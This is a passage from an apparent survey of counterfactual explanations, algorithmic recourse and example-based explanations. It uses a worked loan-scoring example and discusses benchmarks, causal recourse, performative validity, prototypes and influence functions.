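| 52.5 | 55 | 650 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | No |
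| 48 | 46 | 650 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2 | No |
| 40 | 30 | 650 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 | No |
| 40 | 25 | 655 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | Yes |
| 60 | 55 | 665 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | Yes |

All five counterfactuals are valid, but none is best on every criterion. The record nearest by straight-line distance is the only one that changes two features. An applicant whose salary is fixed can use only the third and fourth rows, which are further away than the first by either distance measure. Requiring a record from the data raises the sum of changes from 1.25 to 2.

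Robustness conflicts with closeness almost by definition, because a search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary. If the applicant's income reached $52,400 instead of $52,500, the lender would still refuse. A ten-point margin would require $57,500. Diversity also conflicts with closeness, because every other answer in the set must be at least as far away as the nearest one.

### Benchmark evidence

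*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, including Adult, German Credit, HELOC and LendingClub, using the same data splits and models for each method. No method was best on every measure. Wachter's method and CADEX gave counterfactuals close to the original case, but these could fall in regions with little data. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which model the distribution of the data, gave plausible counterfactuals that were almost always valid. They also came second and third for closeness in the results for single applicants, so a method can give plausible counterfactuals without losing much closeness. AReS, which looks for a fixed change that works for everyone, succeeded for only 17% of cases on Adult.

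The classifiers in CEL were logistic regressions and neural networks, not the boosted trees common in finance. The benchmark also did not measure diversity or robustness.

Other recent comparisons mostly find the same conflicts. *PAR* (2026) reports that more plausible answers were often less close on Adult and two credit datasets, although its own method did well on both measures on one of them. The comparison is weakened because it measured validity and plausibility on features grouped into bands for its own method, but on the raw figures for the others. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Closeness and sparsity tended to go together, while plausibility often reduced diversity, especially where features were strongly related. In the loan data, for example, a plausible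 answer can't raise personal income without also raising neighbourhood income. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) calls the trade-off between closeness and plausibility the least resolved.

Averages can also make a method that often fails look good. The formulas in *FlowCF* (2026) calculate closeness and sparsity only over the cases where a method found a valid answer, so a method that succeeded only for applicants just below the cut-off would look excellent. In CEL, a method called T-CREx gave closer and more plausible answers than its rival but had a very low success rate, so its closeness score means little on its own.

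It is also unclear whether these measures track what people value. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard measures. Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). The trust score records how much closer the changed record lies to cases with the new outcome than to any others. People preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller answers for obesity. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships within a topic, and nobody was rating a decision about themselves. It gives good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that applicants will find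 an explanation helpful, but it doesn't show which measures matter to someone refused a loan.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

None of the three worked answers matches an applicant in the data. This does little harm with the loan formula, because the score changes steadily between the known cases. A flexible model can give erratic results where it has no data. Suppose the lender had no records for incomes between $44,000 and $45,000, and training happened to produce a model that approved applicants in that range with a utilisation of 55 but refused those with the same utilisation who earned more, up to $52,500. The nearest counterfactual would be an income of $44,000. It is valid, very close and sparse, but an applicant who got a raise to $46,000 would be refused again.

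Laugel and colleagues proposed a test for such cases in 2019. A counterfactual is justified if one can move gradually from it to a correctly classified training case with the same outcome without crossing the decision boundary. The $44,000 answer fails because refusals surround it. The three worked answers pass if the approved applicants they connect to did repay. FACE's requirement is much stricter here and would rule out all four answers, because none is a real record.

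Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that models are less reliable in sparse regions, so a borrower who follows the advice and gets the loan may be at high risk of default. But the $44,000 answer is valuable to an auditor because it exposes a fault in the model. Removing unsupported counterfactuals improves the advice but can hide such faults.

### The hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that explanations picking out a few features are useful only under four assumptions, which advocates of such explanations seldom defend.

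Counterfactuals offered as advice assume that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. But a person can't raise their income directly. They can change jobs, which resets their length of employment, or wait for a raise, which lengthens it. If the model uses both features, the new job may leave them short of approval even at the recommended income, while the raise may be enough at a lower one. Wachter and colleagues had partly answered this objection in advance. They noted that a counterfactual can also help people find errors in their records, which only need to be corrected. They also doubted that lenders could build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. Their response justifies using counterfactuals to find errors, but not as advice.

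Scaling features by their spread in the data assumes that equal scaled changes are equally difficult. This is arbitrary, as the loan example shows. If a second lender used the same formula but its customers' incomes had a typical spread of less than $7,500, a $12,500 raise would count as more than 1.67 units. Cutting utilisation to 30 would then give the smallest sum of changes, even though the applicant, the formula and the labour market were the same. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure difficulty in money, time or effort, but the amount required differs from person to person.

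Mothilal and colleagues accept that how common a feature is in the data is a poor guide to how hard it is to acquire. A degree, for example, is hard to get even if many people have one. They let users supply their own weights for the difficulty of each change. That helps people who can judge the difficulty, but Barocas and colleagues doubt that applicants can list everything that matters. A lender could collect the information itself, from health to family plans, but doing so to respect applicants' autonomy would intrude on their privacy.

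A counterfactual explanation can suggest a change that conflicts with the rest of the person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance, for example, should not stay in their current one just to improve their length of employment. An explanation can also mislead by what it omits, because an applicant told only to earn more isn't warned that changing jobs could hurt their application. Exact methods can enforce such rules once somebody has written them down, but the lender doesn't know most of them.

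The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in one direction and has only two outcomes. Advice based on one model can become wrong when the lender replaces it. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, someone advised to stay longer in a job can stay too long. Requiring the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases solves that problem, at least for features where a single direction makes sense. Loan decisions also have more than two outcomes because lenders set interest rates, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may be no use to a borrower who wants only a cheap one.

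These arguments describe what can go wrong but give no figures for how often it does. Barocas and colleagues themselves call for records of what successful applicants actually did.

### Who chooses the answer

Every combination on the straight line between the income-only and utilisation-only answers scores 650, so infinitely many counterfactuals only just reverse the decision. If the lender minimises a weighted sum of changes, its weights determine which of the two answers the applicant receives. If it minimises a weighted straight-line distance, it can choose weights that select any point in between. A lender that preferred not to discuss card use could therefore choose weights that produce the income-only answer, without saying anything false.

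Barocas and colleagues expect some lenders to use this freedom for their own benefit, for instance by explaining how to qualify for whichever interest rate is most profitable to the lender. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Diverse sets of counterfactuals and interactive tools would give applicants more of the choice, but lenders are reluctant to offer them because each extra answer reveals more of the model.

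In a more modest version, the lender would choose its distance measure before seeing any applications and report the smallest sufficient change in each feature the applicant says they can alter. It would tell our applicant that an income of $52,500 or a utilisation of 30% would have been enough. In models with many features, some applicants will be too far below the cut-off for any single change to work, and the lender will again have to choose which combinations of changes to mention.

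## Algorithmic recourse: changes a person can make and their consequences

The statement "an income of $52,500 would have been enough" describes a different record that the lender would have approved. It leaves out how the applicant could reach that income and what else in the record would change in the process. Advice on algorithmic recourse must include an action the applicant can take and a prediction of its effects, which depend on how the action would change the applicant's circumstances as well as on the lender's formula.

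### The cheapest feasible action

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the change a that solves

min cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's record, f(x + a) = +1 means the model approves the record after change a, and A(x) is the set of changes feasible for this person. Without the restriction to A(x), this would be an ordinary search for the nearest counterfactual.

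Feasibility rules are constraints on a. If a feature can't change, its entry in a must be zero. People can gain a PhD but not lose one, so that entry can't be negative. The number of credit cards must be a whole number. The method gives each feature a list of allowed values and passes the problem to an integer programming solver, which either finds the combination that takes the least effort or proves that none exists. The method works only for linear models.

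Ustun and colleagues use percentiles to measure how hard a change is. Under one measure, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. Another measure is the largest percentile shift required in any single feature. Both still base difficulty on how common a value is, an approach that Barocas and colleagues criticised.

In an audit of models trained on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a penalty that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but the models with the largest penalties left some people with no feasible action. Among those who still had one, the median shift required rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The main cause was a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. A lender could replace it with a feature recording recent defaults, so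 that an old default would eventually stop counting against a person.

### People whom no action can help

The loan formula can also leave people with no way to qualify. Someone on a fixed pension of $20,000 who uses none of their credit limit scores 640, so the lender will refuse them as long as it keeps this formula and cut-off.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a test for such cases that works on any type of model. It lists every record that a person could reach through feasible actions and runs the model on each. If every result is a refusal, the person has no recourse. The test can also enforce rules that link features. For example, adding two years of account history must also add at least two years to the person's age, and someone who becomes married can't remain single.

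They illustrate the problem with a small dataset that records only whether people are 60 or over and whether they have applied before. The most accurate model refuses all 42 people who meet both descriptions, because 27 of them default. The other 15 would have repaid, but they can't become younger or erase an earlier application.

This table gives the percentage of refused people in three public credit datasets who had no feasible action. XGBoost is a popular program for gradient boosting.

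| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
| German Credit | 7.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

The random forest was the worst on two datasets and by far the best on the third, so a lender has to check each model it considers. On HELOC, XGBoost was about as accurate as the random forest and would have left fewer people without options. The constraints included only those that apply to everybody, so individual circumstances such as illness or caring duties would raise the real figures. Kothari and colleagues also grouped continuous features into bands, and different bands might give different figures.

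Existing methods often recommended changes that people could not make, which hid the fact that some people had no feasible option. DiCE recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of the people whom XGBoost refused on the HELOC dataset, and it found nothing for another 21.1% although a feasible action existed. Kothari and colleagues ran Ustun's method for the people refused by logistic regression on HELOC. With only simple rules about single features, about 99% seemed to have an option, but under the full set of rules, 22.2% had none.

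A lender may never discover such a mistake, because it learns who repays only from the people it approves. Someone it always refuses can't show that they would have repaid.

### Working out what follows from an action

Ustun's formulation adds the recommended changes to the record and leaves everything else the same. But one change can cause others. For example, a raise may also let the applicant pay off card debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore use a structural causal model to predict the effects of an action. The model has one equation for each feature, which calculates it from its causes and an unobserved term for everything else about the person.

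For the loan applicant, we need an assumption that is not part of the original example: each extra $1,000 of income lowers card utilisation by 3 points. With income in thousands of dollars, the equation is

Utilisation = U − 3 × income

where U represents the applicant's unobserved circumstances, such as spending habits. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved circumstances. The applicant has an income of 40 and a utilisation of 55, so U = 55 + 120 = 175.
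2. Apply the action. Set income to 45 and keep U at 175.
3. Compute what follows. Utilisation becomes 175 − 135 = 40, and the score becomes 600 + 90 − 40 = 650.

Each extra $1,000 adds two points directly and three through utilisation, so the applicant, who needs 25 points, needs a raise of $5,000. Ignoring the effect on utilisation would put the target at $52,500, and an applicant who reached it would score 687.5, far more than they needed.

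Features can now change without anyone acting on them directly. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a credit score, which people can't set but which depends on their salary and savings. The second step also varies with the kind of action. Someone whose family gives them money will normally keep saving from their salary too, so the gift should be added to the equation for savings instead of replacing it.

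Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who changes only the features a counterfactual changes is guaranteed to end up with the counterfactual record only if those features affect no others. On German Credit data, they compared counterfactual advice with advice from a causal method that accounts for such effects. For a man of 32 who wanted $1,938, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan. Across 50 refused people, the counterfactual advice required 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. The causal method could not have required more effort, because it chooses the easiest action from a set that includes the counterfactual one. The size of the difference depends on equations that they fitted to the data and treated as true.

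### When the causal model is uncertain

The 3-point link is only an assumption, and the advice is sensitive to it:

| Effect of an extra $1,000 on utilisation | Income needed | Score at $45,000 | Score at $52,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points lower | $45,000 | 650 | 687.5 |
| 1 point lower | $48,334 | 640 | 662.5 |
| None | $52,500 | 635 | 650 |
| 1 point higher | $65,000 | 630 | 637.5 |

If people spend more on their cards when they earn more, as in the last row, even an applicant who reaches $52,500 is refused again. It is therefore not safe to ignore the link between income and card spending by default.

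The lender can't tell from its records which row is right. Income and utilisation are unrelated in those records, so if the lender estimated the link in the usual way, it would find no effect. The 3-point link could still be real if something unrecorded, such as more expensive habits among people who earn more, pushed their utilisation back up by the same amount.

More data would not fully solve this. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its success without knowing the true equations. Two sets of equations can fit all observations and experiments equally well, yet predict different outcomes for the same individual. A randomised trial could show how a raise changes utilisation on average, but not how it would change this applicant's.

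They propose two ways to give advice that will probably work. One averages over many possible equations and requires

expected model output ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and a larger γ gives a more cautious recommendation. The other uses the average effect on people who match the applicant in every feature that the action leaves alone.

In simulated loan applications with seven variables, advice based on fitted linear equations led to approval only 19% of the time when the lender used a logistic regression. Averaging over possible equations raised this to 100%, but the average recommended change rose from 15.4% to 18.0% of each feature's range. Advice from the true equations also always worked, with an average change of 15.8%, so not knowing the equations made the changes about 14% larger. Advice based on similar people worked 94% of the time, with an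 average change of 23.7%. The problem was much smaller when the lender used a random forest, where even the linear equations worked 94% of the time. But every method was given the correct information about which features affected which, and the simulation had no hidden common causes. The loan example has a hidden common cause if higher earners really do have more expensive habits.

### Approval without becoming a better risk

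Suppose the applicant owes $5,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit. If the card company doubles the limit, utilisation falls to 27.5% and the score rises to 652.5. The lender then approves the loan, although the applicant owes as much as before. Paying off $2,500 would also secure approval, by lowering utilisation to 30%, and would reduce the applicant's debt.

A person can sometimes change a model's decision without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this acceptance without improvement. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms, and a visitor who takes cough drops may pass but is just as infectious. Causal recourse as Karimi and colleagues defined it doesn't prevent this, since its equations cover the features and the model's decision but not the actual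 outcome, such as whether a visitor is infected or a borrower repays.

Recourse methods can produce strange suggestions. One option that Ustun and colleagues generated for a man in the German Credit data was to take a smaller loan, add a guarantor and drop his co-applicant, among other changes. The model would then have approved him, but losing someone who shares responsibility for the loan would not in itself make him a better risk.

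König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action that makes the good outcome itself likely enough:

min cost(a) subject to P(good outcome after a, given the person's record) ≥ γ

The lender may still reject an applicant who improves, because the model's prediction may not reflect the improvement. If the model's predictions remain accurate after people act, the probability of approval is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t), where t is the lender's threshold. With γ = 0.95, this minimum is 0.9 for a lender with t = 0.5 and 0.5 for a stricter lender with t = 0.9.

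The improvement method was tested on four simulated datasets. In the three where gaming was possible, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse produced almost no real improvement. In a simulated hiring process, both recommended that applicants add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The improvement method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which took more effort but made applicants better qualified. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which a lender would struggle to obtain for something as complicated as repayment.

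*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) represents the change in features and the change in outcome separately, as x′ = x + Gₓᵀa and y′ = y + Gᵧᵀa, where the two G matrices contain the effects of each action. For the higher card limit, the effect on features is large and the effect on the outcome is zero.

Advice limited to real improvements is less useful to people who want to contest a decision. König and colleagues accept this and would also offer them other explanations.

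### Whether recourse makes decisions less accurate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven argue in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) that recourse can lead to more wrong decisions even when people genuinely improve. A wrong decision here means approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid.

Take 100 refused applicants who all follow the lender's advice, and suppose that 20 of them would have repaid a loan. The lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Without the advice, it refuses all 100 and makes 20 mistakes. With the advice, the applicants move just far enough to reach the decision boundary, where the chance of repayment is 50%. What happens next depends on whether their real chances change:

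- In what Fokkema and colleagues call the compliant case, the applicants become as likely to repay as other people with their new features. The lender approves all 100, and 50 default.
- In the defiant case, only the features change. The lender approves all 100, and 80 default.

The mistakes rise from 20 to 50 or 80. The theorem assumes that the model is the most accurate one possible and that the smallest change takes people exactly to the boundary. Fokkema and colleagues extend it to imperfect models. In the defiant case, errors don't fall if at least half of those who follow the advice would have defaulted. In the compliant case, that share must exceed half by a margin ε, which measures how far the true chances at the boundary are from 50%.

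The arithmetic is right, but more mistakes do not always leave people worse off. In the compliant case, the number who can repay rises from 20 to 50, and all 50 now get loans. If the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, its net gain from these 100 applicants is zero, as it was before. The 50 who default are worse off. In the defiant case, both the lender and most of the borrowers are worse off.

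The result also depends on the advice taking people only as far as the boundary. If it took them to an 80% chance of repayment, the compliant case would produce 20 mistakes, the same as refusing everyone, and stronger advice would produce fewer. Fokkema and colleagues reply that methods that go further do so for reasons other than accuracy, so any gain in accuracy is luck.

A lender may also respond by raising its cut-off. Suppose it goes from 650 to 675, and applicants act on advice only if they are at most 25 points short. The lender would end up approving the same people as before, but those who originally scored between 650 and 675 would have to raise their scores first. Their effort is wasted unless it makes them better risks, in which case the lender has fewer defaults. This is the only case where Fokkema and colleagues find an advantage.

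They also simulated the compliant case, using a second model to estimate how likely each person was to have the good outcome after the recommended changes. On census data, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30% when people's data were altered to match Wachter's counterfactuals, and for the two largest neural networks it rose from 16% to 38%. With gradient-boosted trees it fell from 15% to 5%, a notable exception because lenders often use them. Errors also rose in most of the HELOC tests, but the results on Give Me Credit varied too much to show whether errors rose or fell.

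Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. This standard is very demanding and gives no weight to an applicant's interest in some control over the decision. Their results make a better case against advice that takes applicants only as far as the decision boundary, and against advice that people can follow without improving, than against recourse in general.

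### Advice that stops working

An applicant may follow advice for a year and then find that the lender has replaced its model. König and colleagues simulated a mild version of this by training other models on the same data, with accuracy similar to the original's. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, but they accepted people who had followed improvement advice nearly as often as the original model did. Real lenders retrain on new data, which can change a model more.

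When a model is retrained, the new data may include people who followed recourse advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls a recourse method performatively valid if everyone whose action earns a favorable decision from the original model also gets one from the updated model, however much of the new training data comes from people who acted on advice.

Suppose many of the lender's customers get higher card limits and then default. The lender retrains its model, which now gives utilisation half as much weight:

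Score = 580 + 2 × income − 0.5 × utilisation

The average score for the original four kinds of applicant is still 660, and the cut-off is still 650.

| What the applicant did | Income ($1,000s) | Utilisation (%) | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a raise (no effect on utilisation) | 52.5 | 55 | 650 | 657.5 |
| Got a higher card limit | 40 | 27.5 | 652.5 | 646.25 |
| Paid off $2,500 | 40 | 30 | 650 | 645 |

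The model can't distinguish the applicant who paid off debt from the one who got a higher limit, so both are refused. Advice that leads to real improvement can therefore fail if other people can produce the same figures without improving.

Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. If the lender has money for only three loans and four applicants reach 650, one must miss out. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies how people who followed advice compete with each other and with new applicants. It trains a system to recommend changes that should remain sufficient over a chosen period, so people can delay reapplying. The paper describes a trade-off between how feasible the recommendations are and how likely they are to stay valid.

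The simplest protection is a margin, meaning that the applicant makes a larger change than the current formula requires. To qualify under the retrained formula, the applicant who reduced their debt would have needed a utilisation of 20% instead of 30%, which means paying off another $1,000. Ustun and colleagues suggest a margin for a different reason, that applicants may unknowingly change features the advice didn't mention.

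*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes shifting some of this burden to the lender. Several models are usually about equally accurate, so the lender can look for a new one that still approves the people who followed its earlier advice. This protects borrowers only at a lender that commits to doing so.

A lender could also promise to honour its advice until a stated date, even if it changes its model before then. König and colleagues think advice should either have an expiry date or never expire, because otherwise people can't plan around it. But a promise to approve anyone whose credit utilisation falls to 30% would also cover people who had only got a higher card limit. The lender would have to approve them even after learning that they were likely to default.

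## Explaining a decision by similar cases

A counterfactual often describes a record that belongs to nobody. A lender can instead point to other people's cases, for example by telling the applicant how earlier borrowers with the same income and card use had repaid. Explanations by example use four kinds of case:

- A nearest neighbour is the recorded case closest to the applicant on some measure of distance.
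- A prototype is a typical member of a group, such as approved applicants. A criticism is a member that the prototypes represent badly.
- An influential training case is a record whose removal from the training data would noticeably change the model's output for this applicant.
- A semi-factual is a changed record that gets the same decision, as in "Even if your income had been higher, you would still have been refused."

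Unlike an influential case, a neighbour or a prototype may have had no effect on the model. To compare them, suppose the lender fitted the loan formula to 80 past loans, 20 for each kind of applicant.

| Income ($1,000s) | Card utilisation (%) | Repaid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 655 |
| 40 | 55 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 625 |
| 60 | 25 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 695 |
| 60 | 55 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 665 |

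The score is 600 plus the percentage who repaid, so the cut-off of 650 corresponds to a 50% chance of repayment.

### Two approved applicants at the same distance

Our applicant's nearest neighbours are people with exactly the same record. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) gives an example of such an explanation, in which a bank refuses a customer because it refused an earlier one with the same profile. But a fixed formula gives identical records the same result, so the earlier refusal shows only that the bank is consistent. Whether the neighbours repaid their loans is more informative. Of the 20 earlier borrowers with our applicant's record, 15 defaulted, which is some evidence that the refusal was reasonable.

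To learn what separated them from approval, the applicant needs to see the nearest approved applicant. As in the FACE example, two kinds of applicant tie for nearest, one with an income of 40 and a utilisation of 25, the other with 60 and 55. The applicant will conclude that utilisation was the reason if the lender shows only the first, or that income was if it shows only the second. A program may break the tie by taking whichever row comes first in the file.

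Other ways of measuring distance remove the tie, but they disagree about who is nearest:

| Measure of distance | To (40, 25) | To (60, 55) | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 2 | 2 | Depends on the tie-break |
| Raw figures, income in thousands of dollars | 30 | 20 | Income |
| Raw figures, income in dollars | 30 | 20,000 | Utilisation |
| Standard deviations, adding neighbourhood income | 2 | 4 | Utilisation |
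| Difference in score | 30 | 40 | Utilisation |

Recording income in dollars instead of thousands reverses the explanation, and so does including neighbourhood income, which the formula doesn't use. A lender could make either choice without thinking about explanations, so the applicant should see both approved cases, or at least learn how the lender measured distance. Showing real records can also breach the privacy of the people in them, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

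### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, choose prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset. They measure the resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x, x′) − (2/nm) Σ k(x, z) + (1/m²) Σ k(z, z′)

Here x and x′ run over the n records and z and z′ over the m prototypes. The kernel k measures similarity. It is usually 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The first term is the average similarity within the data and doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second lowers MMD² when prototypes are close to many records, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble each other. A low MMD² therefore means the prototypes cover the data well without repeating each other.

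The method, MMD-critic, starts with no prototypes and keeps adding the record that lowers MMD² the most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction, as Jitkrittum (2017) explains in slides on the paper. To find criticisms, MMD-critic calculates for each remaining record

f(x) = average similarity to the data − average similarity to the prototypes

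and picks records where f is far from zero. An extra term favours criticisms that differ from each other.

Suppose there is one approved applicant of each kind, and similarity is 0.5 at a distance of two standard deviations and 0.25 between people who differ by that much on both features. The best single prototype is the applicant with income 60 and utilisation 25, whose MMD² is 0.611 − 1.333 + 1 = 0.278, compared with 0.444 for either of the others. This prototype is also the approved applicant least like ours. Someone who saw it might think they needed both a higher income and a lower utilisation, when either would have been enough. The other two approved applicants are the criticisms, each with an f of 0.083. They are more useful to our applicant than the prototype, but a lender that shows only one criticism must break the same tie as before.

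Kim and colleagues tested their method on four people, who assigned animal photographs to groups. Accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms and 75% with prototypes alone. With four participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Prototypes describe a group, so they may not be specific to the applicant. The credit-scoring study in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) used the same prototype for every case it presented. ProtoDash, introduced in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives some prototypes more weight than others. UniPROT, a more recent method, gives them equal weight, and its paper reports that this represents minority classes better.

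*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a credit demonstration in which ProtoDash shows a loan officer past customers who had similar profiles to the current applicant and whose repayment records matched the model's prediction for the applicant. Selecting cases this way is a weakness if the officer is supposed to judge the risk independently. For our applicant, the officer would see some of the 15 borrowers who defaulted and none of the five who repaid, so a 75% risk of default could look like a certainty.

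### Influential training cases

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's output would change if its developers had trained it without a particular record. Retraining the model once for every record is usually too slow, so they estimate the answer from the slopes of the loss, which measures the model's error on a case:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

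- ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on training record z as the model's parameters (its internal numerical values) change. It represents how strongly the record pulls on the parameters and in which direction. In logistic regression, for example, a record that the model already predicts well pulls weakly.
- H is the curvature of the average loss over all n training records. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a pull into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the other records offer little resistance.
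- ∇L(z_test) is how sensitive the loss on the case we want to explain is to the parameters.

I is the rate at which the loss on z_test changes as z gets more weight. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the loss changes by about −I/n.

The loss on a refused applicant depends on whether they would have repaid, which the lender doesn't know. But the same reasoning works for the score itself if we replace ∇L(z_test) with the slope of the applicant's score:

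Change in score after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇score(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the lender fitted its formula by least squares, removing one of the 80 past borrowers would change our applicant's score by about these amounts:

| Income of borrower removed | Utilisation | If they repaid | If they defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | −2.81 | +0.94 |
| 40 | 25 | −0.56 | +0.69 |
| 60 | 55 | −0.44 | +0.81 |
| 60 | 25 | +0.06 | −1.19 |

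The most influential records are those of the five people who had the same income and utilisation as the applicant but repaid. The next most influential record is that of the one borrower with an income of 60 and a utilisation of 25 who defaulted. That default made a high income and low utilisation count for less, which helps somebody who has neither. A search for similar cases would have missed this borrower, who differs from the applicant on both features.

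The estimate of −2.81 is close to the −2.92 that retraining would give. But the applicant is 25 points short, so no single past borrower accounts for the refusal. With thousands of records, each one would usually affect the score even less.

A few training records can strongly affect decisions about a kind of person the model has rarely seen. Koh and Liang showed this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes about other children. In one mistake they examined, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. Identifying such influential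 records could help someone contest a decision, but it requires access to the model and its training data.

### How accurate the estimates are

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining the model. The estimates closely matched the retraining results for logistic regression, and the correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, had less success with neural networks. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, they ranked training records by estimated influence and compared this with the ranking from retraining. The correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without the penalty. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse.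 They tested only the case with the largest error and the most influential sixth of the training records, so these figures don't describe a typical case.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) treats the cause of this fragility as unclear and re-examines how researchers validate the estimates. Retraining is itself an imperfect standard. Basu and colleagues found that its results could be noisy on a very large image dataset.

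A more basic limitation for lenders is that the formula needs a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters. Boosted trees don't provide one, because a small change to a test in a tree can move a borrower to another branch. Methods based on retraining avoid this requirement. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes one such method, datamodelling, which fits a simple model to predict the output from the subset of data used in training. This requires retraining the original model on many subsets.

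Recent work on language models has instead reduced the computation needed for slope-based estimates. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), some methods compress the slopes and one, TracIn, drops the curvature term. Koh and Liang had found that leaving out the curvature can be misleading. When they did so in a test on handwritten digits, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

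### "Even if" explanations

*Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) traces early work on semi-factuals to a search for cases that explained the query better than its nearest neighbours did. Some methods start from a counterfactual, because it identifies a feature that can reverse the decision. The income-only counterfactual for our applicant is $52,500. An income of $52,000 scores 649, so the lender can truthfully write, "Even if you had earned $12,000 more, we would still have refused you." Other methods don't use a counterfactual. If they accepted only real records, they would find no semi-factual here, because everyone the lender refused has the same income and utilisation.

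The statement about the extra $12,000 is true but discouraging. An applicant would probably infer that income was not the problem, even though another $500 would have led to approval. A lender that uses a semi-factual like this should also state the point at which the decision changes. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* recommends semi-factuals for bad news because they provoke less negative emotion than counterfactuals. Lenders may prefer them for that reason, but it doesn't show that applicants learn more from them.

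Semi-factuals are more useful for showing how secure an approval is. Someone with an income of 60 and a utilisation of 55 could learn that they would have qualified even at a utilisation of 70. Semi-factuals can also rule out a suspected reason for a decision. A refused applicant could be told, "Even if you had lived in a richer neighbourhood, with the same income and card use, we would still have refused you", which is true for every neighbourhood under the loan formula.

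### Whether people and models see the same similarity

Explaining a decision by neighbours assumes that people the applicant considers similar are also similar in the model's calculations. The loan formula shows how this can fail. Someone with an income of 60 and a utilisation of 95 gets the same score as our applicant, 625, but few loan officers would call the two similar. An officer might also see two people from the same neighbourhood as similar, although the formula does not use where they live.

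In models that distinguished photographs of dogs and fish, Koh and Liang found that the training images most similar to a test image were not always the most influential. In one model, which worked much like a nearest-neighbour method, training images very different from the test image had almost no influence. In a neural network, influence was much less related to similarity, and some of the images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs.

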